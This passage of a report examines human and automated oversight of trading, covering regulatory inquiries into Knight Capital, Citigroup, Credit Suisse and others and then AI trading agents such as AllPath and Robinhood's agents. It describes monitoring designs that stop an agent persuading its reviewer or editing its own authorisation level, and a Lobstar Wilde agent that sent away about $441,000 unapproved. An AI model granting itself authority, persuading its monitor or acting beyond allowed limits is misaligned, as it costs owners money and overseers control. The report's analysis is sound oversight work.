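| Pay for accurate decisions | Came with less rejection of good share forecasts, but combined with feedback; paid bankers did not beat the AI | Mixed |

Reviewers take longer when they form their own judgment before seeing the machine's advice. A reviewer who needs five minutes per order instead of one can handle 96 orders in an eight-hour day instead of 480. Judging first also doesn't remove the influence of the advice. In Choi and colleagues' study, participants chose a portfolio before seeing the AI's, and most still changed theirs to be closer to it.

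Paying reviewers for accuracy can reward them for approving everything when bad orders are rare. If 1 order in 100 is bad, a reviewer who approves every order is right 99% of the time and earns almost the full bonus. A firm could instead base the bonus on a test set with many planted bad orders and enough good ones that refusing every order wouldn't earn a large bonus either.

Explanations from the machine have had inconsistent effects. A short rationale made no detectable difference in the pension experiment. In a pilot study of lending decisions, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) found that people were worse at telling good advice from bad when the system also showed them predicted outcomes. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when they make the answer easy to check. A link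 to the profit figure in a company's accounts would do this, but a long argument for buying the shares would not.

A firm could also show a human reviewer the order and the independent records before the agent's argument for the order. Anthropic tested a related approach with a model reviewer rather than a human one. It removes the agent's own messages from what the model reads, so that the agent cannot persuade the model to approve. The model performed worse when Anthropic included those messages and the results from the agent's tools.

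### How far the results carry over to a trading desk

Mistakes are far more common in most of these experiments than they should be on a trading desk. About half of the savings bank's 24 test loans had defaulted, and the share-price algorithm was wrong 30% of the time. Because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier, trading reviewers may miss a larger share of mistakes than these participants did. But traders also have training, colleagues to consult and careers to protect. The size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

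The findings on attention probably apply best to obvious mistakes, such as an order with a misplaced decimal point, which resembles a plainly dangerous command. The reviewer still has to stop when an alert appears, unlike the Citigroup trader who dismissed pop-up warnings in 2022. The lending results are a weaker guide to whether a reviewer can recognise a bad investment, because a trade's profit or loss doesn't reliably show whether it was a sound decision.

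This also makes one ability much slower to test than the other. A firm can plant 20 faulty orders and learn within days whether its reviewer notices them. To test the reviewer's investment judgement, it would have to track what the refused trades would have earned. If 55% of them would have lost money, compared with 50% of all proposals, the firm would need about 780 refusals for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take 15 years at one refusal a week.

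## Official findings on trading losses that human layers did not stop

Official inquiries into trading losses cover conditions that experiments leave out, such as colleagues on leave, tools that fail on a public holiday and clients the firm is afraid to lose. Investigators can learn about these conditions because they can read a firm's emails, system logs and audit reports. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 lost money when software carried out orders that nobody intended. JPMorgan in 2012 and Credit Suisse in 2021 lost far more on positions that people had built or allowed over months, so their cases are evidence about human risk layers, not automated execution. The case of Two Sigma, a hedge fund manager, concerns access to the models behind its trades.

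### Knight Capital: a fault beyond the last gate

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight checked orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed some orders internally. These checks all took place before orders reached the router. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

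The fault went back to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors and reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old code on all eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

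When the market opened on August 1, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and about $3.15 billion of short positions in other stocks, and lost more than $460 million on them. More checks before the router would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with the customers' orders.

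Staff could have found the fault before trading began. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Whether a careful employee would have noticed them depends partly on how many similar emails arrived on an ordinary day.

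After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any program that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits or send alerts, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held several kinds of positions, staff could not quickly tell where they had come from.

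The unwanted positions totaled about $6.65 billion, growing by roughly $2.5 million a second on average. If the $2 million limit had been able to block orders, it would have taken effect within about a second. Even a $500 million limit would have stopped the router after three or four minutes.

Knight could have disconnected the router without knowing what was wrong with it, but it had no procedure for when staff should do so. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

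Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect, but they mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certification after eight senior employees had signed similar statements, all relying on reviews that had overlooked the same risk. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

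### Citigroup: what the limits stopped and the warnings let through

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units instead of the dollar value. A unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created sell orders in 349 stocks with a total value of $444 billion.

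Two regulators traced these orders through Citigroup's controls. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) has the most detailed account of the orders, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds the history of the controls. The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

The trader checked the order's value in a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

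A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss all at once by clicking "Override soft warnings". The other button, "Cancel all", would have cancelled every order. The trader overrode the soft blocks, then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion.

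| Control | Kind | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on each order | Fixed | $248bn | $196bn |
| Soft warnings | Trader can dismiss | None | $196bn |
| Final confirmation | Trader can dismiss | None | $196bn |
| Checks on entry to the trading algorithm | Fixed | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Fixed, but staff can release the orders | $163bn | $24.6bn |
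| Two monitoring teams | Human | None | $24.6bn |
| Cancellation by the trader | Human | Everything not yet sold | None |

*Rounded figures. Citigroup had already sold part of most of the suspended orders.*

Fixed controls stopped about $418 billion (94%) of the $444 billion, while the warnings that the trader could dismiss stopped none of it. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

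One soft warning, which applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, was designed to catch this mistake. But it also needed the missing market data, so it displayed only a message that the system could not find the total. This was a common-cause error, because the missing data disabled both the warning and the check that the trader relied on. The final confirmation did show a total, but the trader had already seen the expected number.

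### Why the hard limits were not enough

Citigroup's London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each order but none on the value of a whole basket, so a basket of 349 stocks could in theory reach $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard basket limit in 2013, and it was $4 billion by 2022. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have cancelled all the orders.

After the incident, Citigroup cut the limit on each order to $250 million and added a $4 billion limit on each basket. The lower order limit could still have let through up to $73 billion of the 291 orders that passed the original limit, so the basket limit matters more. But $4 billion is almost 70 times the size of the order the trader meant to place. A mistaken $3 billion basket would pass both limits if no order in it exceeded $250 million, although other controls might catch some of the orders.

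Another fixed control suspended trading in a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices more volatile. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the incident, more than two years later. The control suspended only eight of the orders, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more.

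Traders also had reason not to take the pop-ups seriously. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed one that described a real problem with an order, which led to a small loss. According to the PRA, the trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit that year found that managers in Europe did not monitor whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Experiments on repeated permission requests suggest that people pay less attention to such warnings over time, and Citigroup was not checking whether this had happened to its traders.

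### Alerts that nobody acted on

Citigroup had two teams to monitor orders during trading. The team responsible for the London desk's orders was on scheduled leave, and at 8:48, eight minutes before the trader sent the basket, it handed over to a desk that normally monitored clients' orders. Within seconds of the orders arriving, that desk's monitoring tool showed 284 alerts, each for an order above $25 million. The desk's staff did not escalate the alerts. As prices fell, they phoned other trading desks and searched the news for a cause.

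The second team looked for signs of disorderly markets, but its software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, while checking a risk system to make sure that a junior colleague had recorded the client's side of the trade. The system showed a large and growing bet against European shares when it should have shown a bet on rising prices. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 9:10:30. Citigroup had been selling an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, a rate that would have added about $350 million of unwanted sales in those three and a half minutes.

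A person did stop the last orders, which supports human monitoring in one respect. The useful signal was the desk's total position, which came from a different system that did not depend on the trader's original check. The two monitoring teams had hundreds of separate alerts, but neither recognised in time that they came from one mistake. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million.

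### JPMorgan: a new model and an old limit

Staff at JPMorgan had much more time. In 2012, the bank's chief investment office, which invested its surplus deposits, lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, the news site Insider Monkey's account of a US Senate subcommittee's investigation, describes several warnings that staff overrode or explained away.

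The office adopted a new model for value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a short period, excluding the rarest and worst outcomes. The new model halved the calculated risk overnight. A change like this can end a breach of a risk limit without anyone selling anything. If a portfolio has a VaR of $130 million and a limit of $100 million, halving the estimate brings it to $65 million, and traders can then take more risk. Approving the model has much the same effect as doubling the limit, but it may look like a technical matter.

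Another model estimated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, which turned out to be about right. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". Risk staff sometimes have to reject implausible estimates, but the office now had one model showing much less risk than before and another showing that an enormous loss was possible. It had good reason to stop adding to the position until someone had explained the difference.

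By February 2012, a separate set of risk measures had reached about 270% of the allowed amount. Ina Drew, who ran the office, agreed to raise the limit, writing that she did not remember it and that it was outdated. According to an end-of-day email on April 17, the portfolio had exceeded the limit by 1,074% and had been in breach for 71 days. Drew may have been right that the limit was a poor one, but the office had no limits requiring it to spread its investments, and raising or ignoring this one without replacing it left the portfolio with less control than before.

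### Credit Suisse: a year of breaches

Archegos was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money, run by the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. Credit Suisse let Archegos bet on shares through swaps, contracts in which the bank paid Archegos when a share rose and Archegos paid the bank when it fell. Archegos deposited money in advance, called initial margin, to protect the bank in case Archegos could not pay. In 2019, at Archegos's request, Credit Suisse cut its standard initial margin on these swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%.

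The initial margin stayed the same in dollars while the shares rose, so it covered a shrinking part of the risk. For example, $7.5 million is 7.5% of a $100 million position, but only 5% once the position is worth $150 million. If the shares then fall by 20% and the client cannot pay, the initial margin covers a quarter of the $30 million loss.

Traders and a specialist risk team within the business formed the first line of defence at Credit Suisse. A separate credit risk department, in the second line, set limits and reviewed clients. From September 2020, a committee of senior executives also examined clients with large exposures. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, shows that staff in these layers repeatedly saw the danger.

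| Date | What the bank's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Estimated exposure if Archegos defaulted was over ten times the $20m limit | Asked the business whether it was comfortable with the margin; it said yes |
| July 2020 | A simulated market crash produced an exposure of $828m, against a limit of $250m | Discussed new margin rules but did not introduce them |
| September 2020 | Exposure was nearly twice the limit even in a milder simulation | Used the milder simulation until February; the senior committee set no deadline |
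| Early 2021 | Archegos's credit rating had worsened | Raised the two limits to $50m and $500m |
| March 8, 2021 | Archegos had $20bn of swap positions; the next-largest client had $5bn | Senior committee gave staff a few weeks to introduce new margin rules |

During the week of March 22, the prices of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply. Archegos could not pay, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. The investment bank's chief executive and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on the evening of March 24, two days before the default.

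### Staff who could refuse and did not

Credit Suisse's contract with Archegos let it demand more initial margin at three days' notice, but managers worried that Archegos would move to another bank. The head of the specialist risk team had previously been a salesman covering Archegos. In February 2021, software engineers told him that the bank's existing rules for Archegos's ordinary share trades would require another $3 billion in margin if applied to its swaps. He asked an analyst to design more lenient rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he told the credit risk department about the higher figure.

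The credit risk department was formally independent but often accepted the business's arguments. It agreed to the milder simulation and twice supported temporarily raising the amount of simulated loss that one of the bank's UK companies would accept. In 2020, one of its analysts had warned his supervisor that the specialist team lacked people willing to resist the sales staff. The supervisor agreed, but when the two followed up, the team told them it was making progress.

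Dual authorisation did not prevent the loss either. Around February 2021, Credit Suisse staff arranged that no money should go to Archegos without explicit approval from both the business and the credit risk department. Between March 11 and 19, both groups approved payments totalling $2.4 billion, while Archegos ignored the proposed margin rules. Archegos was probably entitled to withdraw some of that money unless the bank first raised its initial margin. If the bank had done so and kept the full $2.4 billion, it might have avoided up to 44% of the loss, although a large margin demand could also have caused Archegos to default sooner.

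In 2020, the swap desk did repeatedly refuse to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margin, and in February 2021 Archegos agreed to provide another $500 million of initial margin, mostly from money already at the bank. But Archegos kept buying other shares, and its existing positions kept growing. Refusing individual trades could not control the total, and neither could a cap on each order.

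Credit Suisse had changed its method for estimating exposure in January 2020, and both risk teams doubted the new figures for all clients. Their doubts make the slow response to the first breaches more understandable, but they do not explain the response to the simulated losses, which were calculated with a different method and also showed a serious problem.

### Changes that bypassed approval

An approval process also fails if someone can alter the system after approval. In January 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties to settle SEC claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025), the firm took four years to address vulnerabilities that employees had noticed in its investment models. The vulnerabilities concerned access to live trading models, and the case included unauthorised changes to those models. Two Sigma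 repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

A reviewer of individual trades would have struggled to catch such a change, because orders from a model with altered forecast calculations can still be of normal size, at fair prices and within every limit. A better control is to require a second person's approval before model developers can change the live version, and to have a program compare the live version with the approved one. The SEC also alleged that Two Sigma broke a whistleblower protection rule, which matters for oversight because employees may be the first to know about such a weakness.

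Citigroup had a similar problem with its limits, because traders in effect controlled one that was meant to constrain them. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quoted prices to clients, without the approval required by bank policy. The PRA found that the traders did not know they needed approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the PRA did not link them to the mistaken basket in 2022.

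A change can also disable a control by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some checks that duplicated those in another system, and a software bug switched off others, including the one that caught duplicate orders. In May, a program sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose risk staff had received no alerts because the bug had disabled the control that would have triggered them. Testing each system separately can miss such faults, and the PRA criticised Citigroup for not testing how orders moved through several systems in sequence.

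### Comparing the causes

Lack of time explains less of this record than the speed of automated trading might suggest.

| Case | Time available after the first warning | Who could have acted | Main reasons they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before the market opened, then 45 minutes | Technology staff and senior managers | Unread emails; no rule for disconnecting the router |
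| Citigroup | 14 minutes | The trader and two monitoring teams | Optional warnings; missing data; filtered or unanswered alerts |
| JPMorgan | At least 71 days | The head of the office and its risk managers | Distrust of the limit and of a warning from one model |
| Credit Suisse | Almost a year | The business, the credit risk department and senior executives | Fear of losing a client; weak challenge; no deadlines |
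| Two Sigma | Four years | Managers responsible for the models | Known weaknesses left in place |

Minutes mattered only at Knight and Citigroup, and Knight's staff had received emails about the fault well before the first bad trade. A faster alert would have done little at Credit Suisse, where people had discussed the problem for months. An automatic rule would have helped more, such as one that stopped new swaps until Archegos was back within its limits. The rule would have had to use the original limits, because staff later relaxed both the limits and the test.

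Several firms already had a version of the missing control in another part of their business. Knight automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when their losses passed a limit. Citigroup had the basket limit in New York, and Credit Suisse could adjust margins automatically on swaps for some European and Asian clients. An annual review could look for such gaps by comparing limits across desks.

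The cases broadly fit the earlier prediction that large losses come from shared mistakes or from many acceptable orders that add up. Knight's router sent millions of small orders, and much of Citigroup's basket passed because each order was below its limit. The people in Credit Suisse's layers had the same information and the same fear of losing the client. None of the five cases involved several careful, independent reviewers missing the same bad order by chance. But five well-known cases are too few to confirm the theory.

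### What inquiries leave out

Official findings can show how human layers fail but not how often, because regulators investigate trades that caused losses or broke rules, and seldom those that a reviewer stopped. If reviewers stopped 190 of 200 dangerous trades, inquiries into the ten that caused losses would each find that reviewers had failed. If they stopped only 20, inquiries into the other 180 would find the same thing.

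Judgements about causes have the same problem. Knight had no second technician to check its installation, but other brokers may have gone without this check for years without a large loss. The SEC said a double-check could have identified the missed server, which is plausible but untested. Investigators also know which warning mattered, which staff at the time had to pick out from many that did not.

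The accounts have different limitations. Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and Citigroup received a 30% discount on its fines for settling early. The Credit Suisse report drew on more than 80 interviews and 10 million documents and other records, but the bank's directors commissioned it, and it places most of the blame on the managers and risk staff below them. Its account of the limits and payments is more reliable than its judgement about who was most at fault, because records can confirm the amounts and dates.

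Official findings on these losses cover only cases that human layers did not stop, and records of near misses would help correct for that selection. In 2020, the PRA told firms to use their own histories of losses and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. It later criticised Citigroup's March 2021 reply for not addressing this. Thirteen months after that reply, a Citigroup trader entered the $444 billion basket.

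Even a complete record would be difficult to interpret when a reviewer stops a risky position instead of an obvious mistake. Archegos's net assets grew from about $2 billion in April 2020 to $9.8 billion by mid-December. If Credit Suisse's risk staff had forced Archegos to leave in April, the bank would have seen a former client make billions elsewhere, and the decision would have looked like an expensive error for most of the following year.

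## Agents in live use, with and without human approval

Inquiries into losses rarely cover the trades that a reviewer stopped, but the builder of an agent can log every proposal, including the refused ones. Zhang (2026) gives such a record in *AllPath* for a trading agent that ran first with human approval of its strategy changes and then without it. In the same year, several US brokers let ordinary customers hand trading over to agents on a much larger scale, but published far less about what the customers approve or refuse.

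### How AllPath divides the work

AllPath is a personal trading agent that has run since August 2026 with a single human operator. It trades US shares and options in a paper account at live market prices. A second account copies the operator's real holdings. AllPath can't send orders for this account; it only records approved decisions, and the operator places any real trades by hand.

In AllPath, each strategy is a text file with a thesis (the reason for holding the share), a set of rules, an authorisation level and a status. A typical rule is to sell the whole holding if the price falls below $170. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes, as in Jia and colleagues' rule-based system, but in AllPath, language models can propose the rules. When a rule's condition is met, the authorisation level determines whether the program notifies the operator, holds an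 order for approval or sends it at once.

Every order must also pass a risk gate with fixed caps on order value, trades per day and exposure to options. Only the operator can change these caps. The value caps never block an order that closes an option position, because doing so could trap the operator in a risky holding.

Each night, a language model reviews the day. It starts from a briefing that code compiles from executed orders, price moves and the strategy files, and by default it can make up to 12 rounds of further enquiries. It can't place orders, approve anything or edit a strategy. It can influence later trading only by saving notes to the agent's memory or proposing a change to a strategy. A separate model chats with the operator and can propose orders and strategy changes, but it can't approve them either.

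### Three checks on a change of strategy

Before AllPath applies a change to a strategy, code makes three checks:

- The strategy file must be identical, byte for byte, to the one the model used when it wrote the proposal.
- The version number must go up, which keeps the history in order.
- Only the thesis and the rules may change. The authorisation level and the status must stay as they were.

If a proposal fails any of these, it goes back to the queue and the strategy stays the same.

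Comparing the files matters when two changes overlap. Suppose a model reads a file with a stop-loss at $140 and proposes a new rule for buying. Before the operator reviews the proposal, another change raises the stop-loss to $150. The proposal still contains the old line, so approving it would return the stop-loss to $140, and an operator thinking about the purchase might not notice. A reviewer assigned to attack the system found a fault of this kind before the system went into use.

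Freezing the authorisation level prevents an agent from giving itself more authority. If a model could edit that field, it could change "confirm" to "auto", and no later order would need approval. A person reading a long proposal could easily miss the one altered word. A strategy's status is just as sensitive, because AllPath monitors only active strategies, so a stop-loss in a paused one does nothing.

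The freeze covers who may act, but not how much the rules allow. One proposal would have raised the limits on the size of a holding. It passed all the checks because those limits were conditions inside the rules. The operator refused it, but it would have taken effect within minutes under the policy AllPath adopted later. The caps in the risk gate would still have applied to each order.

### Approval first, then automatic changes

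From August 11 to 27, every change the nightly review proposed needed the operator's approval. From the evening of August 27 until October 2, AllPath applied proposed changes itself once they passed the checks.

| Changes proposed by the nightly review | With human approval | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 2.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Proposals | 6 | 56 |
| Took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Refused by the operator | 2 | Not applicable |
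| Blocked by the three checks | 0 | 0 |
| Time from proposal to outcome | Median 8.8 hours, longest 80.7 hours | About two minutes at most |

The first change the operator approved fixed a faulty limit. The strategy for Nvidia shares had a target holding of 0.2, or 20% of the account, but its rules allowed more purchases while the holding was below 12. The program read 12 as 1,200%, so the limit could never stop a purchase. The model that ran the nightly review found the mismatch and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2. A model reviewer can therefore find faults in fixed controls that a person has overlooked.

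The two refusals concerned the chipmakers TSMC and Nvidia. Their shares had risen too high for AllPath's rules for buying on a dip to apply, and the model proposed buying nearer the current price. The operator believed that the industry was cyclical and preferred to wait for prices to fall, an objection that could not have come from checking the form of a proposal.

It isn't clear that the objection was right. Zhang does not report the account's return, and seven and a half weeks would be too short to judge it anyway. The operator's reasons were also written down from memory, two weeks or more after the proposals. With only six decisions, the data are compatible with a true refusal rate from about 4% to 78%.

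The 56 automatic changes affected 20 strategies and added 19 rules. They moved five stop-losses further from the market price and four closer to it, so they did not steadily loosen them. But the operator removed 11 of the 19 added rules through the chat model, after a median of eight days and a maximum of 17. A later nightly review removed two more.

Four of those 11 removals, and so four of the 11 delays behind the eight-day median, came from one decision. On August 31, the nightly review added the same rule for selling options to four strategies, and on September 8 the operator removed it from all four. Zhang also cautions that a removal doesn't prove a rule was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. No edit to the condition of an existing rule was reversed. The edits may have been better than the additions, or an altered number may be harder to notice than a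 new rule.

Zhang fairly concludes that oversight moved to a later time instead of disappearing, but the delay has different consequences in the two periods. A good change typically waits overnight for approval, whereas an unwanted rule can trade for a week when no approval is required, limited only by the fixed caps. Advance approval also took little work here. AllPath produced 119 proposals in the whole period, including those from the chat model, which is two or three a day. The reviewer in the earlier example had to check 480 orders a day.

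Waiting for approval costs more when the proposal is an order, because prices can move in the meantime. One note in the agent's memory recorded approval delays of about 20 to 120 minutes, during which prices moved. In one case, a rule to sell Micron shares above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, and the operator refused one of them. Only code checked the other orders.

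The chat model's proposals still needed approval throughout. During the automatic period, the operator approved 53 of 57 (93%) and refused one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The approval rate is little evidence of how carefully the operator read the proposals, because they came out of conversations in which the operator may have asked for the change.

The zero in the table does not show that the three checks were useless. Code also tests a proposal's form when a model submits it, so the count may leave out drafts that never reached the queue. A separate safeguard would have required approval for changes again, until the operator reset the system, if the account had fallen far enough below its peak. The account never fell that far, so this safeguard went untested.

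### Stop-losses that nobody had switched on

All four of AllPath's live strategies once sat in draft status for days. The program doesn't monitor drafts, so their stop-losses weren't working, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. None of the gates could catch this because there was no order or proposal to check. The operator found the problem by hand, and the screens now mark such strategies "not monitored" and show when the program last checked prices. Similarly, Citigroup's risk staff received no alerts when the software bug switched off one of its duplicate-order checks.

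Other faults also left the operator or the program with a false picture of the account:

- A screen presented the time an order was submitted as the time it was filled. The operator thought a trade had gone through at 16:27 on a Monday, but it happened at 9:34 the next morning.
- The broker's system answered some option orders with a success code but no order number, because the market was closed. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as spent, although no trades existed. The operator noticed while reading the journal.
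- A missing outside program stopped AllPath from closing option positions for two and a half hours, after it had already sold the related shares. It made 18 failed attempts before the orders went through.

Zhang emphasises that the most instructive faults passed every gate and that the operator found them by hand. Code did better across the full catalogue, which lists 20 items. Review before release found 13 of them. Six appeared in live operation, and code caught or contained three of those.

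The fixes mostly gave the operator more accurate information. One example of AllPath's approval screen shows a rule to buy AMD shares below $155. The price was $154.62 when the rule triggered but had risen to $164.15 by the time of review. The screen displays both prices and the 6.2% difference, which code recalculates every time someone opens the screen. A reviewer who saw only the original proposal could have approved a purchase that no longer satisfied the rule.

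### One operator and no money at risk

AllPath's operator is also the paper's first author, so the choice of what to highlight is less independent than the counts from the system's log. The operator had attention and pride at stake, but no capital. Zhang notes that a person with real money at risk might be more vigilant, or might anxiously overrule good proposals. Because the bias could go either way, this weakens the paper's suggestion that its findings on human review are a lower bound.

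The market changed between the two consecutive periods. A rally in August made rules for buying on a dip unreachable, which prompted both of the refused proposals. Without random assignment, comparing two refusals out of six proposals with 11 removals out of 19 rules can't establish which policy is safer, and Zhang does not claim that it does. A better test would randomly assign each night's proposals to human approval or automatic use and track the results of both groups.

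### Connecting an agent to a retail account

Robinhood, a US online broker, began letting customers connect their own agents to their accounts in May 2026. A customer connects a product such as ChatGPT or Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents use outside services, and opens a separate account for the agent. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, holdings and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but can trade only in the separate one.

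At first, agents could place only ordinary share orders, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*. The comparison site Finder reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency, though they can't place options orders that combine several contracts. They also can't transfer cryptocurrency out of the account.

The Information reported more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened one. Finder has since put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion of trades. That averages about $8,000 of trades per account. The 200,000 accounts are equivalent to only about 0.7% of the 28.7 million customers with funded accounts reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump*, and some customers who opened one may never have used it.

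In its September announcement, Robinhood also introduced agents that are built into its app and need no technical setup. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that customers could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Despite that headline, Robinhood described the agents that day as coming soon to eligible US customers.

### What the customer approves

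Approval means different things at different brokers. Finder compared the published terms of five companies, and the table combines its findings with Robinhood's documents.

| Product | What the customer approves | Limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, customer's own agent | Each order, or only a general instruction to trade | Money in a separate account |
| Robinhood, built-in agent | Each order, unless the customer turns this off | Money in a separate account |
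| Public Agents | Each agent before it starts | Must act within the customer's brokerage account |
| SoFi, using Composer | The trading rules | The rules themselves |
| Coinbase for Agents | A budget, permitted assets and maximum trade size | Separate sub-account with those caps |
| Coinbase Advisor | Every action | The approval step |
| Webull | No approval step listed; the customer must verify orders | No separate account described |

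Robinhood warns that a customer's own agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. In its May launch statement, Robinhood (2026) promised that agents would preview orders "when appropriate". Confirmation therefore appears to depend on the agent following its instructions, not on separate code.

Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes a setting for its built-in agents, on by default, that has the customer review each trade before the agent places it. Customers can turn it off at any time, and many users of Claude Code bypassed a similar default. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will carry out a standing instruction around the clock, for example by looking for trades overnight. If the customer is asleep, those orders would have to wait until morning or go out without approval.

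People could not realistically approve every action an agent takes, as opposed to every trade. By late September, agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or nearly 200 times per account, although many of those uses were probably requests for data.

When a customer has approved only a general instruction, a change to the agent's data can have the same effect as an order. An article on Mondaq, a legal news site, gives the example of an executive who tells an agent to keep shares in the executive's own company below 25% of a £1 million portfolio. The shares are worth £250,000. When the executive moves £200,000 of cash to an account the agent doesn't monitor, the shares make up 31% of the remaining £800,000, so the agent sells some.

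Nobody gave an order to sell, and the cash may have moved for an unrelated reason. But if the executive knew that bad results were coming and moved the cash to trigger the sale, it could be insider dealing under UK law. A firm whose approval process covers only the wording of the instruction would miss this, so it would also have to log changes to the data and accounts the agent relies on.

### Budgets and losses

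A separate account limits how much the agent can lose. If a customer deposits $2,000 and the agent only buys shares with it, the most the customer can lose is $2,000, however many orders the agent sends and even if the customer never looks at the account. But the agent can still lose the whole deposit, and the customer can always add more. A separate account also doesn't keep the customer's other accounts private, because an agent connected to Robinhood can read those too.

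Coinbase for Agents also lets customers cap trade size and list permitted assets. These controls can catch some mistakes before the whole budget is gone. With a $2,000 budget and a $100 cap per trade, an agent that misreads an instruction can spend at most $100 on a single trade, although a faulty agent could repeat that trade 20 times.

All five companies leave investment losses with the customer, according to Finder. Robinhood does not supervise or audit customers' own agents, and states that it is not responsible for losses from the agents' decisions. It says its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, which may help settle disputes. It also notifies the customer of each trade, but too late to stop it. Coinbase Advisor is a registered investment adviser with a legal duty to act in its clients' interests, but it also tells customers that they are responsible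 for their own trading.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a US brokerage fails and assets go missing. It does not cover a fall in a share's price or an agent's mistaken purchase. The market access rule still requires brokers to check customers' share orders against limits, but these limits mainly protect the broker.

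The brokers' terms may not settle who is responsible. In June 2026, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker's duties still apply when another company's AI places the trade. When Finder published its comparison, it had found no public reply. Until regulators answer, retail customers do a risk officer's job without the colleagues, separate records or training that a firm would provide.

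### An agent that gave away its whole holding

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 of cryptocurrency and instead sent tokens with a market value of about $441,000. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent a crypto wallet holding $50,000, an X account and the ability to trade, and its transactions didn't need human approval.

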